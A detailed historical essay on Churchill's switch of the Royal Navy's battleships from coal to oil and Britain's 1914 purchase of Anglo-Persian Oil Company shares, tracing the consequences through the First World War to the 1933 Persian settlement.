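# Churchill's Switch of the Royal Navy from Coal to Oil, and Its Use as a Comparison for AI

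## Why the Admiralty chose oil, 1911 to 1913

Between 1911 and 1914 Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty (the cabinet minister responsible for the Royal Navy), committed Britain's newest battleships to oil. Britain had abundant coal but almost no oil, so the change made the fleet depend on fuel imported by sea. To help secure the supply, the government bought control of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a young firm producing oil in Persia (now Iran), in 1914. Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*, takes its title from Churchill's account of the decision. The episode is a standard case in the study of energy security, meaning reliable access to enough fuel at an affordable price, in war as well as in peace. It can also be compared with today's spending on AI chips and the electricity to run them.

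The Admiralty, the department that ran the Navy, was then competing with Germany to build warships. HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, had a main battery of only big guns and outclassed older battleships. This gave the German navy, under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, a chance to compete from a nearly equal start. By 1913 Britain had built or begun 27 ships of the new type and Germany 17. Churchill took office in October 1911, just after the Agadir crisis, a dispute over Morocco that had brought the great powers close to war. In his memoir *The World Crisis* (1923), Churchill counts 17 German battleships always ready to fight, soon to be 25, and says he responded by raising the British number from 33 to 49.

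Britain had a strong position in coal. Gibson (2012), in *British Strategy and Oil, 1914-1923*, reports that Britain mined 292 million metric tons in 1913 and exported 100 million, while Germany exported 35 million and the United States, which mined far more than either, exported only 20 million. The world's best coal for warships came only from south Wales. Britain also had coaling stations all over the world and could influence other countries' naval operations by supplying or refusing coal. It supplied the American fleet at Hong Kong just before the Spanish-American War of 1898 and refused coal to Russia during the Russo-Japanese War.

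Admiral John Fisher was the most vocal advocate of oil. He had retired in 1910 as First Sea Lord, the Navy's professional head, but Churchill consulted him constantly. Fisher's letters of January 1912, which Churchill prints, are mostly capitals and underlining. In them Fisher demanded speed above everything and fast ships that burned "all oil", and he told Churchill, "You have got to plunge for three years ahead!"

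### What was already settled

The Navy was already using oil when Churchill took charge of it. By his own count, the fleet had 56 destroyers, built or under construction, that could burn only oil, and 74 submarines that depended on it. Nearly all the other ships carried some oil to spray onto their coal fires. Naval Gazing (2018), a site on warship history, traces that practice to the King Edward VII class, battleships of the early 1900s, and notes that the heavy fuel oil of the time was hard to burn efficiently. The Russians had tried burning oil first, in half the boilers of a Black Sea battleship, because oil from Baku was easier to get there than coal, but the trial went badly and they returned to coal.

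The British had wavered too. In 1908 the Admiralty built large oil-burning destroyers capable of 33 knots (a knot is one nautical mile an hour), but the expense and the supply problem alarmed it, and for two years it went back to coal-burners that made 27. The naval historian Christopher Bell, quoted in The Churchill Project's *Churchill at the Admiralty* (2015), credits Churchill with completing the conversion but believes it started before he arrived.

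The remaining question was whether battleships should also burn oil. Churchill writes that small craft did not use enough oil to make its supply a serious naval problem, but that building many more oil-burning ships would make British naval supremacy depend on oil.

### What oil did for a ship

Fuel oil gives off very roughly 30% more heat than the same weight of good steam coal. Churchill puts the gain in range at 40% for the same weight of fuel, which is more than the heat alone explains. The remaining gain of about 8% (1.4 divided by 1.3) would have to come from burning the fuel more efficiently. This is plausible because an oil spray burns steadily, whereas a coal fire loses heat each time a stoker opens the door to feed it or rake out the ash.

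Oil also produced more steam from a given boiler. Stokers could shovel coal only so fast, but a pump could increase the flow of oil in moments, so an oil-fired ship could reach full speed much sooner. The Revenge class, the battleships of the 1913 programme, come close to a controlled test because the Admiralty changed their fuel from mainly coal to oil alone during construction. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, records that their planned power rose from 31,000 to 40,000 horsepower, and Naval Gazing adds that they kept their original boilers, designed for coal. If both are right, the change of fuel increased power by about 29% with much the same machinery.

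Oil furnaces also needed fewer than half as many stokers as coal furnaces. A coal-burning ship emptied its nearest bunkers first, so the longer it steamed, the more men it needed to carry coal from the far ones, taking them from the guns if necessary. According to Churchill, nearly a hundred men in the battlecruiser Lion did nothing but shovel coal from one steel chamber to another.

Crews hated loading coal. A sailor from the American battleship Connecticut, quoted by the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, remembered taking on about 2,000 tons in bags of about 500 pounds, which works out to eight or nine thousand bags. Men below then had to spread the coal through about 20 bunkers with shovels. At a brisk 200 tons an hour, the job would take ten hours, during which the ship could not fight. With oil, the crew connected a few pipes and pumps moved the fuel aboard.

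Oil-burning ships could also refuel by pipe from a tanker at sea, though Churchill specified "in calm weather". He estimated that a quarter of a coal-burning fleet was always away from its station, refuelling in harbour. If tankers could keep the whole fleet at sea, the number of ships on station would rise by a third without building any more. In 1898, when the Spanish squadron tried to break out of Santiago, four of the blockading American ships were 45 miles away taking on coal.

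### From the gun to the fuel

These advantages were not new in 1911 and had not been enough to move the battleships off coal, but a bigger gun led the Admiralty to make the switch.

The newest British battleships carried ten 13.5-inch guns, and Churchill wanted 15-inch guns for the ships of the 1912 programme. No modern gun of that size existed, and testing a trial gun first would have taken a year. Several of his advisers preferred to wait, but Fisher urged him to go ahead, and Churchill ordered the whole set untested. Eight of the new guns fired a heavier broadside than ten of the old. Churchill put the weights at about 16,000 and 14,000 pounds, though the shell weight he gives elsewhere works out to 15,360 pounds for the new guns. The designers could therefore leave out the fifth turret and use the space for something else.

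Churchill and his admirals wanted oil for speed. Battle fleets of the time expected to fight in parallel lines. A squadron strong enough to fight battleships and fast enough to draw ahead could get round the front of the enemy's line and concentrate its fire on the leading ships. Battlecruisers had the speed for this but not the armour. The Admiralty asked its War College how fast such a "Fast Division" would have to be to get round the German fleet of 1914 or 1915. The College answered 25 knots, four more than the ship then being designed could make.

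Four knots may not sound like much. But the resistance of the water rises roughly with the square of a ship's speed, and power is resistance multiplied by speed, so the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube:

(25 ÷ 21)³ ≈ 1.69

A 19% increase in speed, from 21 knots to 25, therefore takes about 69% more power. If the slower ship needed around 30,000 horsepower, the faster one needed around 50,000, the figure Churchill gives. Omitting the fifth turret made room for more boilers, but not enough, and he concluded that only oil could drive such ships at 25 knots.

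The cube law is a rule of thumb that understates the power a ship needs at high speed, when a growing share of the power goes into making waves. The five ships built to this design, the Queen Elizabeth class, had machinery of 75,000 horsepower and reached about 24 knots, although Churchill's memoir gives their minimum speed as 25. If anything, the shortfall strengthens his engineering case for oil, since a coal-burning version would have been slower still.

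### The case against, and Churchill's reply

Churchill sets out the objections. Britain had the world's best steam coal, "safe in our mines under our own hand", whereas oil would have to cross the oceans in peace and in war. The Navy would need enough oil in reserve to fight for many months without a new cargo, and the tanks holding it near the naval ports might be attacked by an enemy. It would need one fleet of tankers to bring the oil to Britain and another to take it out to the warships. Foreign trusts controlled the world's supply and could set the price. Because the rules of public finance forbade borrowing even for one-off works, Parliament had to vote all the money year by year, on top of naval budgets that were already under fierce attack.

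A battleship was supposed to cost £2.25 million, but each Queen Elizabeth cost over £3 million. The oil reserve, with its tanks and tankers, cost more than £10 million, which was more than the price of three of the new ships, though Churchill says the Navy would have needed part of it anyway.

He leaves out one objection that naval architects took seriously. Full coal bunkers along a ship's sides helped to stop shell splinters and slow flooding, and a ship without coal lost that protection. But a bunker protects only while it is full, and oil can be stored in awkward spaces low in the hull from which no one could shovel coal. The switch was also a diplomatic loss, because Britain could deny coal to other navies but would now depend on a fuel that other countries could withhold.

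Churchill does not dispute any of the drawbacks he lists. He compares them to storm waves rolling towards a harbour and asks whether the Navy should stay inside. If it came through, he writes, it would have better ships and crews, greater economy and more fighting power, and "mastery itself was the prize of the venture". He then gives the reason for haste: "A year gained over a rival might make the difference." So he means naval mastery, which depends on first solving the problem of supply. The passage dates from 1923, when he knew how the war had ended.

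Churchill was less certain in what he wrote at the time. On 11 June 1912, four months before Portsmouth dockyard laid down the Queen Elizabeth, he asked Fisher to lead a Royal Commission on the oil supply and to crack the nut, "if indeed it is crackable". He knew that the navy was designing the ship before it had secured the fuel supply.

### One decision or many

The familiar account credits the Navy with foresight. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 8 Overview*, a course page on Yergin's chapter, praises its "foresight to switch" and calls the advantages obvious. *A Farewell to King Coal* (Ediger and Bowlus, 2018) gives a different account, which begins in 1898, thirteen years before Churchill reached the Admiralty, and covers the British, German and American navies, all of which sought to move to oil for a military advantage. It argues that these states first created the problem of oil-supply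 security by doing so. Their governments' efforts to solve it brought large new supplies onto the market and prices fell, which put oil in a position to overtake coal in the wider economy.

This fits Gibson's finding that British industry took up oil more slowly than the Navy because coal was cheaper. The Navy put performance ahead of cost, so oil was clearly better for its ships before it was better for mills. It also fits the American record, since President Taft began setting aside oil lands for the US Navy in 1910, before Churchill took office at the Admiralty.

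Still, the comparison with the United States supports giving Churchill some credit. The United States was the world's largest oil producer, yet it commissioned a new coal-burning battleship, the Texas, as late as March 1914 and its first oil-fired battleships in 1916. Britain, which had hardly any oil of its own, had the Queen Elizabeth in commission by December 1914. The 15-inch gun and the Fast Division can explain why Britain moved its battleships to oil first despite its weaker supply, while a general drift towards oil cannot.

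The Revenge-class battleships complicate the idea that the Navy switched to oil in a single plunge. Churchill writes that the programmes of 1912 to 1914 rested "irrevocably on oil", with one "lamentable exception" for the battleships of 1913, which he says "were afterwards corrected". He understates the exception. In March 1913, with Churchill in the chair, the Board of Admiralty approved a cheaper and slower battleship that would carry mostly coal. Navypedia lists 3,000 tons of coal and 1,500 of oil, and other figures put the share of coal higher still. According to *Royal Sovereign Class Dreadnought Battleship*, a web history that uses the class's other name, the Admiralty chose coal because it thought 21 knots acceptable for these ships and because Britain had to import oil but not coal.

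About a year after choosing oil for the fast battleships, Churchill's Board of Admiralty went back to coal for the next battleships, and planned eight of them. The change back to oil came during the war, probably from Fisher, who returned as First Sea Lord in October 1914. One account dates his order to that month, and Navypedia dates the altered design to January 1915. The builders completed five ships, all burning only oil. In trials they reached about 22 knots, a knot less than the new design was meant to reach.

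Until then the Admiralty had accepted oil only when a ship needed it to reach a particular speed, and had kept to coal where 21 knots was enough.

### Coal miners and the motive for oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has proposed that coal workers' power to strike was a motive for the switch to oil. As he describes in *Carbon democracy* (2009), huge quantities of coal travelled from a few coalfields along narrow routes of rail, canal and dock, and the many workers at each junction could stop the supply. American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in major industries between 1881 and 1905. In Britain, a single miners' strike in 1890 involved 260,000 people. Mitchell argues that the power to interrupt coal supplies helped to win democratic concessions, and that oil took away some of that power. According to Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), a summary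 of his work, almost every account of Churchill's switch, including Yergin's, leaves out the strikes.

Churchill is unlikely to have thought the supply of Welsh coal perfectly secure. South Wales was the only coalfield that supplied the Navy's best coal, and he was Home Secretary, responsible for public order, during its year-long strike of 1910 to 1911 and the riots at Tonypandy, which were still a sore point in Cardiff in 1949 (Dai Smith, 2022). In 1911 he wrote a long note on the danger of politically motivated strikes. In early 1912, while the oil-fired battleships were taking shape, miners across Britain walked out in their first national strike.

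Churchill's chapter on the decision calls the coal supply safe and never mentions strikes as a reason to give it up. This is weak evidence, because a politician writing in 1923 had every reason not to say that he had wanted to be free of the miners. The Revenge class is stronger evidence. These eight battleships, ordered in March 1913, a year after the national strike, were to burn mainly coal, which would have been odd if fear of strikes had driven the choice of fuel. Mitchell may well be right that oil weakened the miners in the long run, but the record suggests that the Admiralty of 1912 chose it because of guns and speed.

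## How Britain secured the oil, 1912 to 1914

The Navy's demand for oil grew from 1,200 tons in 1902 to 277,850 in 1912, according to figures from R. W. Ferrier, a historian of Anglo-Persian, cited in Natalia Henry's *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion*. When Churchill reached the Admiralty, the Navy had about four months' supply in store and bought its oil on yearly contracts. That had worked while the fleet needed little oil, but the fast battleships would need much more.

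### The Royal Commission

In July 1912 the government set up the Royal Commission on Fuel and Engines to investigate how the Navy should obtain, store and use oil. Fisher chaired it and chose the other members, who were experts in petroleum, geology, engineering and shipbuilding. None was an expert on coal, so the Commission was never likely to advise against oil. It also worked in secret. When a member of Parliament asked on 16 July 1913 whether it had reported, Churchill replied that the inquiry was "strictly confidential" (Hansard, 1913), although it had already reported twice.

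The commission advised the Admiralty in both reports to build storage for four years' supply of oil. George Lambert, a commissioner who was also a junior minister at the Admiralty, signed with a reservation. He noted that the figure assumed peacetime consumption and that the Navy needed an estimate for war.

The tanks were fairly cheap. In a debate of June 1914, printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), an MP who was an oil-company director put the cost of a 5,000-ton tank at about £3,200 or £3,300. At that price, tanks for 800,000 tons, roughly four years of the Navy's consumption at the 1912 rate, would have cost about half a million pounds. The oil to fill them cost more, and its price was rising.

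### "Variety, and in variety alone"

Churchill explained his policy to the Commons on 17 July 1913 (Hansard, 1913). He said the world had produced nearly 50 million tons of crude oil the year before, and the Navy had used less than 200,000 tons, or about 0.4%. (Ferrier's higher figure may include oil for the reserve.) This somewhat understated the Navy's share of the relevant supply, because warships burned the heavy oil left after refiners had taken out the petrol and lamp oil. The oil director estimated the world's supply of this residue at about 20 million tons, which would make the Navy's share closer to 1%, still an amount a rich country could expect to find.

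Price worried Churchill more than quantity. In 1911 oil had cost about the same as coal for the same work, but since then its price had almost doubled, and freight rates had risen by 60 or 70%. He blamed growing demand and a few wealthy companies that were trying to control the market, and told the House that "the open market is becoming an open mockery." A ship built to burn only oil could not switch to coal, so its owner had to pay whatever the sellers asked.

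Churchill proposed that for the next few years the Admiralty replace yearly purchases with contracts of about five years at steady prices. It would spread these contracts over many regions, so that a failure in one place did limited harm, and keep independent producers in business, so that no single group could dictate terms. Where it could, it would get its oil from places under British control or influence and along sea routes that the Navy could protect. He argued that the Navy must not depend on any one country, company, route, oilfield, quality of oil or refining process, because "safety and certainty in oil lie in variety, and in variety alone." Two weeks later he told the House that about twenty-five oil contracts were in force (Hansard, 1913).

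The rule soon proved useful. Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral and opposition MP, pointed out in 1914 that supplies from Romania had stopped when war broke out in the Balkans, and that supplies from Mexico had stopped too.

In the longer term, Churchill wanted the Admiralty to become "the independent owner and producer" of its fuel. It would hold a reserve large enough to last through a war and to wait out high prices in peacetime. It would also buy crude oil cheaply from new fields, refine it, and own or control at least part of its supply at the source. He said the Navy must have this independence before making any fundamental change to a fleet that still ran mainly on coal. That fits his choice of coal for the battleships of 1913, which he called convenient given the price of oil.

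### A company short of money

Anglo-Persian was the obvious candidate for ownership. In 1901 the shah of Persia had granted a concession to William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor. This contract gave D'Arcy the right to find and sell oil across about half a million square miles, three-quarters of the country, in return for payments.

The Admiralty had taken an interest early. Ernest Pretyman, who had run its oil committee, told the Commons in 1914 that D'Arcy had once been close to selling to a foreign syndicate. The Admiralty asked him to wait while it looked for British investors, and it found the Burmah Oil Company and Lord Strathcona. Strathcona asked Pretyman only whether the venture was in the Navy's interest. Drillers struck oil at Masjid-i-Suleiman in May 1908, and the owners formed Anglo-Persian in April 1909.

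Developing the field cost more than twice what the company had expected. It had to lay 150 miles of pipeline to Abadan, near the head of the Persian Gulf, and its refinery there opened three years late. By 1913, Henry writes, the company's short-term debts far exceeded the assets available to pay them. Burmah Oil was advancing the company money to pay the dividend on the company's preference shares, and had advanced nearly £145,000 by June 1914.

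Private investors were reluctant to help. Investors on the stock exchange had turned against small oil companies after a speculative boom collapsed in 1910, and they were especially wary of Persia (G. Gareth Jones, *The British Government and the Oil Companies 1912–1924*, 1977).

In September 1912 Charles Greenway, who ran Anglo-Persian, warned the Foreign Office that Shell wanted to absorb his company. Shell had merged with Royal Dutch in 1907 to form the largest oil group outside America. Greenway stressed that the group was 60% Dutch and that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands. He stressed price to the Admiralty, since a takeover would leave the Navy with one fewer independent seller.

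He proposed a twenty-year fuel contract. The Admiralty would pay part of the price in advance and recover it through a discount of 10 shillings a ton on the first 200,000 tons delivered each year. Over twenty years the discounts would repay £2 million (200,000 tons × 20 years × £0.50), the same amount the government later spent on ordinary shares.

The Foreign Office was persuaded first. In November 1912 Louis Mallet, one of its senior officials, wrote that it should support the company's independence and "subsidise them if necessary". The Admiralty at first refused to consider Greenway's proposals, but by the summer of 1913 it was drafting an agreement. Treasury officials thought it "most objectionable" to tie the government to such a speculative business for twenty years.

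### Slade's inspection

To win over the doubters, Churchill sent Admiral Edmond Slade, a former commander-in-chief in the East Indies, and a team that included geologists to inspect the fields from October 1913 to January 1914. The team reported that the existing field could supply much of the Navy's needs for a considerable time, and that the whole concession, "judiciously worked", would probably safeguard the Navy's fuel supply. They also recommended that the Admiralty take control of the company.

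Churchill later admitted that the Admiralty already had enough information to act in 1913. He told the Commons that a private company would have gone ahead, but that a minister needed "authority which can be cited". So the inspection was partly meant to persuade. But opponents of the purchase objected far more to the oil's location than to the claim that it existed.

### The terms

Anglo-Persian and the government signed the agreement on 20 May 1914, subject to Parliament's approval of the money.

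| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares | £2,000,000 |
| Preference shares | £1,000 |
| First debentures (loans with a prior claim on the company's assets) | £199,000 |
| Equity stake (ownership of part of the company's shares) | 51% |
| Board | Two government directors with a veto |
| Fuel contract | 6 million tons over 20 years, at a secret price |

The £2 million bought new shares, so it went into pipelines, storage and other development rather than to the existing owners. Part of the debenture money repaid recent loans from Burmah Oil, D'Arcy and Strathcona's estate.

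The two directors could veto decisions that affected foreign or military policy. John Gretton, an opposition MP, pointed out that this did not give them control of ordinary business. Anglo-Persian would still charge its other customers the market price, so the purchase would not make oil cheaper for the public. Churchill had said when he opened the debate that the government could instead appoint a majority of the board.

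The fuel contract averaged 300,000 tons a year, more than the Navy had burned in 1912. Yet Churchill said it would cover less than half of the Navy's needs, which means he expected those needs to exceed 600,000 tons a year.

Churchill would not disclose the price, only that it would move on a sliding scale linked to the company's profits. "Whatever we lose in price we gain in profits," he said. This overstated the government's gain, because private investors still owned 49% of the company and would receive their share of anything the Admiralty overpaid.

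### The debate of 17 June 1914

Churchill told the Commons that the purchase would help the Admiralty bargain for oil in peacetime. In war, he argued, the Navy could bring in oil from almost anywhere if it controlled the sea, and if it did not, Britain would lose its grain supply as well. In peace, he said, the Admiralty had suffered "a long steady squeeze by the oil trusts". Once it controlled Anglo-Persian, it could respond to high prices elsewhere by taking more oil from Persia.

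George Lloyd, an opposition MP who had reported on the region's trade for the government, said that command of the sea would not protect wells far inland. Only two areas, Shustar and Kasr-i-Shirin, had producing wells. Armed tribes lived around them, Russian and Turkish troops were not far away, and Persia could not defend the wells. Lloyd thought the purchase broke Churchill's own rule about choosing sources under British control and routes the Navy could protect. He also asked what the government of India thought, since its army would probably have to defend the wells. According to Hansard's *Persian Oil Fields*, Churchill later told MPs that Slade had gone on to Delhi to confer with Indian officials.

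Churchill replied that Britain could manage without the field. The Navy had enough oil in reserve for many months of war and would get most of its supply elsewhere, so losing Persia would only mean paying more for the rest. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, expected the local tribes to guard the pipeline because they earned money from it. At worst, he said, protecting it might take two brigades of British troops. He challenged critics to name a large source outside the Empire that carried less risk. Britain could hardly send troops to protect wells in Mexico, and a neutral United States might refuse to export oil during a war.

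John Dillon, an Irish nationalist, did not believe that any government would put £2 million into an oilfield and then let someone destroy it. He predicted that British troops and the British flag would follow the investment. I think this was the best argument against the purchase, because Churchill had shown only that the Navy could manage without the field, not that ministers would be willing to abandon it.

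Dillon and others also feared a clash with Russia. In 1907 Britain and Russia had divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them, where most of the oil lay. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, welcomed a public challenge to the oil monopolies but warned that commercial concessions tended to become territorial acquisitions. Grey said he had not discussed the purchase with Russia because the concession predated the 1907 agreement, and had not consulted Persia because the terms of the concession would not change.

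The sharpest exchanges concerned Shell. Churchill said the company had always been anxious to serve the Navy, "at a price". Samuel Samuel, an MP and brother of Shell's Sir Marcus Samuel, denied that there was a monopoly and invited the Admiralty to publish what it had paid. The oil director, who supported the purchase, accused Churchill of "Jew-baiting" to win votes (the Samuels were Jewish). He blamed the higher prices on demand, and said heavy oil in Romania had risen from 16 to 66 francs a ton in two years.

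Churchill largely agreed with him in private. Jones cites a June 1913 memorandum in which Churchill attributed the rise in prices more to demand than to price-fixing. Jones concludes that Churchill attacked Shell mainly to secure a majority.

State ownership drew less opposition than one might expect. Churchill compared it with the royal dockyards and the government's manufacture of explosives and torpedoes. Pretyman disliked having the state as a partner in a private company but voted for the investment because he thought the oil was worth the risk. Gretton and Beresford objected more to the secrecy, complaining that the House had to approve the investment without knowing the price of the oil.

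The House approved the money by 254 votes to 18. Henry dates that vote to 7 July, but other accounts give 17 June. A press cable of 18 June, preserved in Papers Past's *Persian Oilfields*, already described the money as granted.

Critics soon complained that the map the Admiralty gave Parliament showed the Chiasurkh field, near Kasr-i-Shirin, in Persia, although a boundary settlement had awarded it to Turkey. Churchill replied on 29 June that Persia had held the area in practice until the middle of that month (Hansard, 1914). On 7 July, Gretton protested that the government had used one of the most important wells to sell the deal and had then lost it (Hansard, 1914). The bill still passed its committee stage unamended on 4 August, the day Britain declared war on Germany.

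### Why the government bought

Ministers called their reasons for the deal "purely naval". Ferrier rejects this and concludes that "it was Company necessity, not national policy" that led to it. According to Henry, Marian Jack gave the Foreign Office the leading role in a detailed study of the negotiations published in 1968. Henry's own account starts with Greenway, who won over the Foreign Office and then, with its help, the Admiralty. In this version, Churchill took up a case that the company had already made. Henry's account fits Jones's wider argument that British firms abroad often drew the state into business by asking for help against foreign rivals.

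The order of events counts against the official explanation. The Foreign Office was ready to subsidise Anglo-Persian in November 1912, when the Admiralty was still resisting, though it said it could not decide whether to provide the money. Ministers had an offer to consider because Greenway had lobbied for one, and they were willing to pay because the Navy had a growing number of oil-burning ships. Pretyman's evidence that the Admiralty had helped to bring in the company's first backers also makes it hard to treat the company and the Navy as separate causes.

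Henry probably gives Churchill's speeches too much credit. As evidence of their effect, Henry quotes a remark that only "a great and vital urgency" could justify the deal, and attributes it to the Earl of Ronaldshay. In Hansard, the speaker is Gretton, who was explaining why he would vote against the deal.

### Would a contract have been enough?

The Admiralty first planned to sign only a supply contract, and Fisher's Commission recommended one. Churchill told the Commons he had gone further because a twenty-year order from the Navy would greatly increase the value of Anglo-Persian, and the taxpayer ought to share in the gain. He also feared that Shell would buy the company.

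An ordinary contract with a stronger seller was not a good alternative. In October 1912 Henri Deterding, the head of the Shell group, called a ten-year fuel contract "absolutely impossible". He would sign long contracts only if either side could cancel with two years' notice. Anglo-Persian needed capital, so it offered a twenty-year contract at a low price.

But the company could have raised that capital without selling shares. Greenway first proposed raising £2 million through advance payments, and the government could have demanded a veto over any sale to Shell in return. That would probably have secured the same oil at a similar price. In 1922 the Admiralty told ministers that the fuel contract favoured the government far more than the company, which suggests that much of the Navy's benefit came from the contract.

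The shares gave the government a claim on the profits and a say in how fast the company developed new wells. Churchill needed that say to threaten Shell with taking more oil from Persia. The shares also made the government the owner of an oilfield that it might have to defend.

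## What the decision brought, and how Yergin tells it, 1914 to 1990

### The fast battleships at Jutland

The main British and German fleets met in battle only once, off Jutland, Denmark, on 31 May 1916. Four of the five Queen Elizabeths were there as the 5th Battle Squadron, and HistoryNet calls them the most formidable ships on either side. They sailed with Vice-Admiral David Beatty's battlecruisers, well ahead of the main fleet under Admiral John Jellicoe. When Beatty met the whole German battle fleet and turned north to lead it towards Jellicoe, the four battleships covered his retreat. Two supported the battlecruisers while the other two, Warspite and Malaya, fired on the leading German battleships at about 19,000 yards. According to Naval Gazing's *Jutland Part 3*, the German battleships hit Malaya seven times without sinking her.

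Speed helped the squadron, though less than Jellicoe had expected. It struggled to open the range, although he believed it could make 24 knots and the fastest German battleships had a designed speed of 20.5. The Admiralty told him afterwards that the pursuing ships could reach 23 knots for a short time. The run north lasted roughly an hour, in which a one-knot advantage gains about 2,000 yards. At 21 knots the squadron would have lost up to 4,000 yards to the same pursuers while under fire from a much larger fleet. But the Admiralty would hardly have sent 21-knot battleships out with battlecruisers.

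The squadron never carried out the manoeuvre for which the War College had requested 25 knots. When Jellicoe formed his line of battle at Jutland, it joined the rear and fought the rearmost German ships. Three battlecruisers that burned mainly coal got ahead of the German line instead. The Germans mistook them for the British battle fleet and turned away, which helped Jellicoe get between them and their base. One of the three, the Invincible, blew up soon afterwards when a shell burst in a turret, and only six of her crew survived. The battlecruisers' success and the loss of the Invincible both support the idea of a fast squadron with heavy armour.

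### Where the wartime oil came from

Britain's plan in 1914 was to build up a reserve in peacetime and buy on the market in war. Gibson shows how much the war increased demand: British oil imports rose from 1.95 million tons in 1913 to 4.19 million in 1917. In February 1918 Allied officials expected Britain's supply for the year to come from these places:

| Source | Tons | Share of Britain's needs |
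| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5,261,600 | 79.4% |
| Persia | 540,000 | 8.1% |
| Mexico | 496,500 | 7.5% |
| Trinidad, Borneo, Sumatra and Burma | 389,000 | 5.9% |
| Britain | 216,000 | 3.3% |

The shares add up to 104% because Britain was going to pass some of the oil on to France.

Persian output more than quadrupled between 1913 and 1918, but it was still only 1.5% of the world's oil, against 73% for the United States. As Churchill had told the Commons in 1914, the Navy got most of its wartime oil from outside Persia. But Britain did not keep to his rule about variety, and came to rely on one foreign country for four-fifths of its oil. Grey's fear that a neutral United States might refuse to export did not come true, because American companies sold to anyone who could pay for the oil and carry it away. By 1917, however, Britain was running short of both money and ships to carry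 the oil.

Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare on 31 January 1917. On 24 May Jellicoe, by then First Sea Lord, told the War Cabinet that the Navy had less than three months' supply of oil and had lost five large tankers in a month. The Navy's stock fell from 747,000 tons at the start of May to 593,000 at the end of June. Rear-Admiral Tothill, the Fourth Sea Lord, calculated that at the current rates of loss and use the oil would run out in January 1918.

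The Admiralty restricted the fleet's movements. To save fuel, it also ordered oil-burning warships, which Britain had designed for speed, to go slowly except in the gravest emergency or in the southern North Sea. In September it asked the United States for four battleships to reinforce the fleet and specified coal-burners.

Going back to coal was no longer practical. The Navy's chief designer reported that oil tanks were in the wrong parts of a ship to store coal. Converting enough ships to make a real difference would have taken all of Britain's warship-building capacity for a year.

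Several committees shared responsibility for oil, and none could overrule the others. In June the War Cabinet put Walter Long, the Colonial Secretary, in charge. Long admitted he knew nothing about oil, and he relied on John Cadman, a petroleum expert. Cadman then ran the Petroleum Executive, a new body that coordinated supply across the government. Gibson dates its creation to August 1917, though other accounts say December.

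Convoys reduced the losses, and cargo ships began carrying fuel oil in their double bottoms, the spaces between the inner and outer hull. By October these spaces were bringing in 85,000 tons a month, but the British told Washington that every three tons of oil carried this way displaced four tons of grain. Long gave oil priority, telling his committee in February 1918 that people could eat potatoes if bread ran short, but nothing could replace oil. The Navy's stock had recovered to 839,000 tons by the end of October 1917, although total British petroleum stocks stayed below the official safety level until September 1918.

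Gibson concludes that the crisis showed buying on the market in wartime was "not viable" and that Britain needed supplies it controlled. This is only partly convincing, because the American ports had plenty of oil and the difficulty was getting it to Britain by tanker. Oil from British-owned wells would have needed tankers too, and Persian oil had about twice as far to travel even through the Suez Canal, so each tanker would have delivered roughly half as much in a year. Buying from more sellers would not have helped much either, since their tankers would have faced the same submarines. More tankers, earlier convoys and a larger reserve would have helped more than owning wells or adding sellers.

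Gibson's conclusion is stronger on dependence. By mid-1917 Britain could not have kept paying for its American imports without American help, and only the United States had tankers to spare. British officials decided they wanted their own oil-bearing territory, and by 1923 this was settled policy, which included keeping Mosul, in northern Iraq, under British control.

Ownership also brought the military commitment that John Dillon had predicted in 1914. Britain sent troops to Mesopotamia, now Iraq, that autumn, partly to protect the Persian oilfields. Grey had thought two brigades might be enough. By November 1918 the force there numbered 408,138, including labourers and other support workers. Gibson attributes most of the campaign's growth to aims other than oil.

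### What the shares earned

The government bought another £3 million of ordinary shares in 1919, according to Hansard (1955). In 1927 Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that the whole holding had cost £5.2 million and was worth £23.6 million at "approximate market prices" (Hansard, 1927). That is growth of about 15% a year, before dividends.

The income was also large. Interest and dividends had reached £16 million by late 1937, according to Hansard (1937), and Hansard (1967) puts the dividends at £261 million by the end of 1966. That is fifty times the £5.2 million, although Hansard (1966) records that the government was by then subscribing for 12.5 million new shares. The fifty-fold figure also overstates the return because a pound bought far less in 1966 than in 1914. When an MP asked for an updated total in Hansard (1969), the Treasury minister replied that,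 for this reason, simply adding up the dividends would not be meaningful.

The government sold most of its shares in four stages. The first sale, in 1977, raised about £560 million and was part of a package agreed with the International Monetary Fund (Hansard, 1977). The second raised £290 million from 80 million shares at £3.63 each (Hansard, 1979), and the third raised £540 million (Hansard, 1983). The fourth, in 1987, covered the main remaining holding and raised £5.5 billion, less £114 million in costs (Hansard, 1988).

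Not all of these sums come from Churchill's purchase. The Bank of England had acquired 20% of the company for £179 million when it rescued Burmah Oil (Davenport, 1977, *The BP bonanza*), and those shares made up about three-tenths of the state's holding before the sales began. The government was also lucky in 1987, because underwriters had guaranteed a price of £3.30 a share before stock markets crashed that October. They and their sub-underwriters had to take up more than 2 billion shares (Hansard, 1987).

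The share purchase was a great success as an investment, but the profits are little help in judging whether the Navy needed the shares. Any private investor who had bought in 1914 and held on would have done about as well, and by the 1980s much of the company's oil came from Alaska and the North Sea.

### Iran and the obsolescing bargain

Under the 1901 concession, Persia was due 16% of the company's net profits, and it received £1.34 million for 1926. The British government's contract reduced this income because it lowered the company's profits by giving the Navy oil at what Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* calls "substantially reduced prices". Churchill had said that Britain would gain in profits whatever it lost in price, but Persia lost royalties with each discount and got no cheap oil in return.

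In 1931, during the Depression, the company's profits fell by 36% and Persia's royalties by 76%. The company paid more than twice as much in British income tax that year as it paid Persia. Persian ministers could not check how it calculated its profits. According to *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, a Foreign Office history, they argued that the shah who granted the concession had been a despot without legitimacy.

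Reza Shah, the new ruler, cancelled the concession in November 1932. Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, and the two sides settled in April 1933. Persia won a payment of four shillings a ton, a fifth of the profits distributed above a set level, and a guaranteed minimum of £750,000 a year. The company gave up three-quarters of its area but kept the best fields. The settlement also extended the concession from 1961 to 1993.

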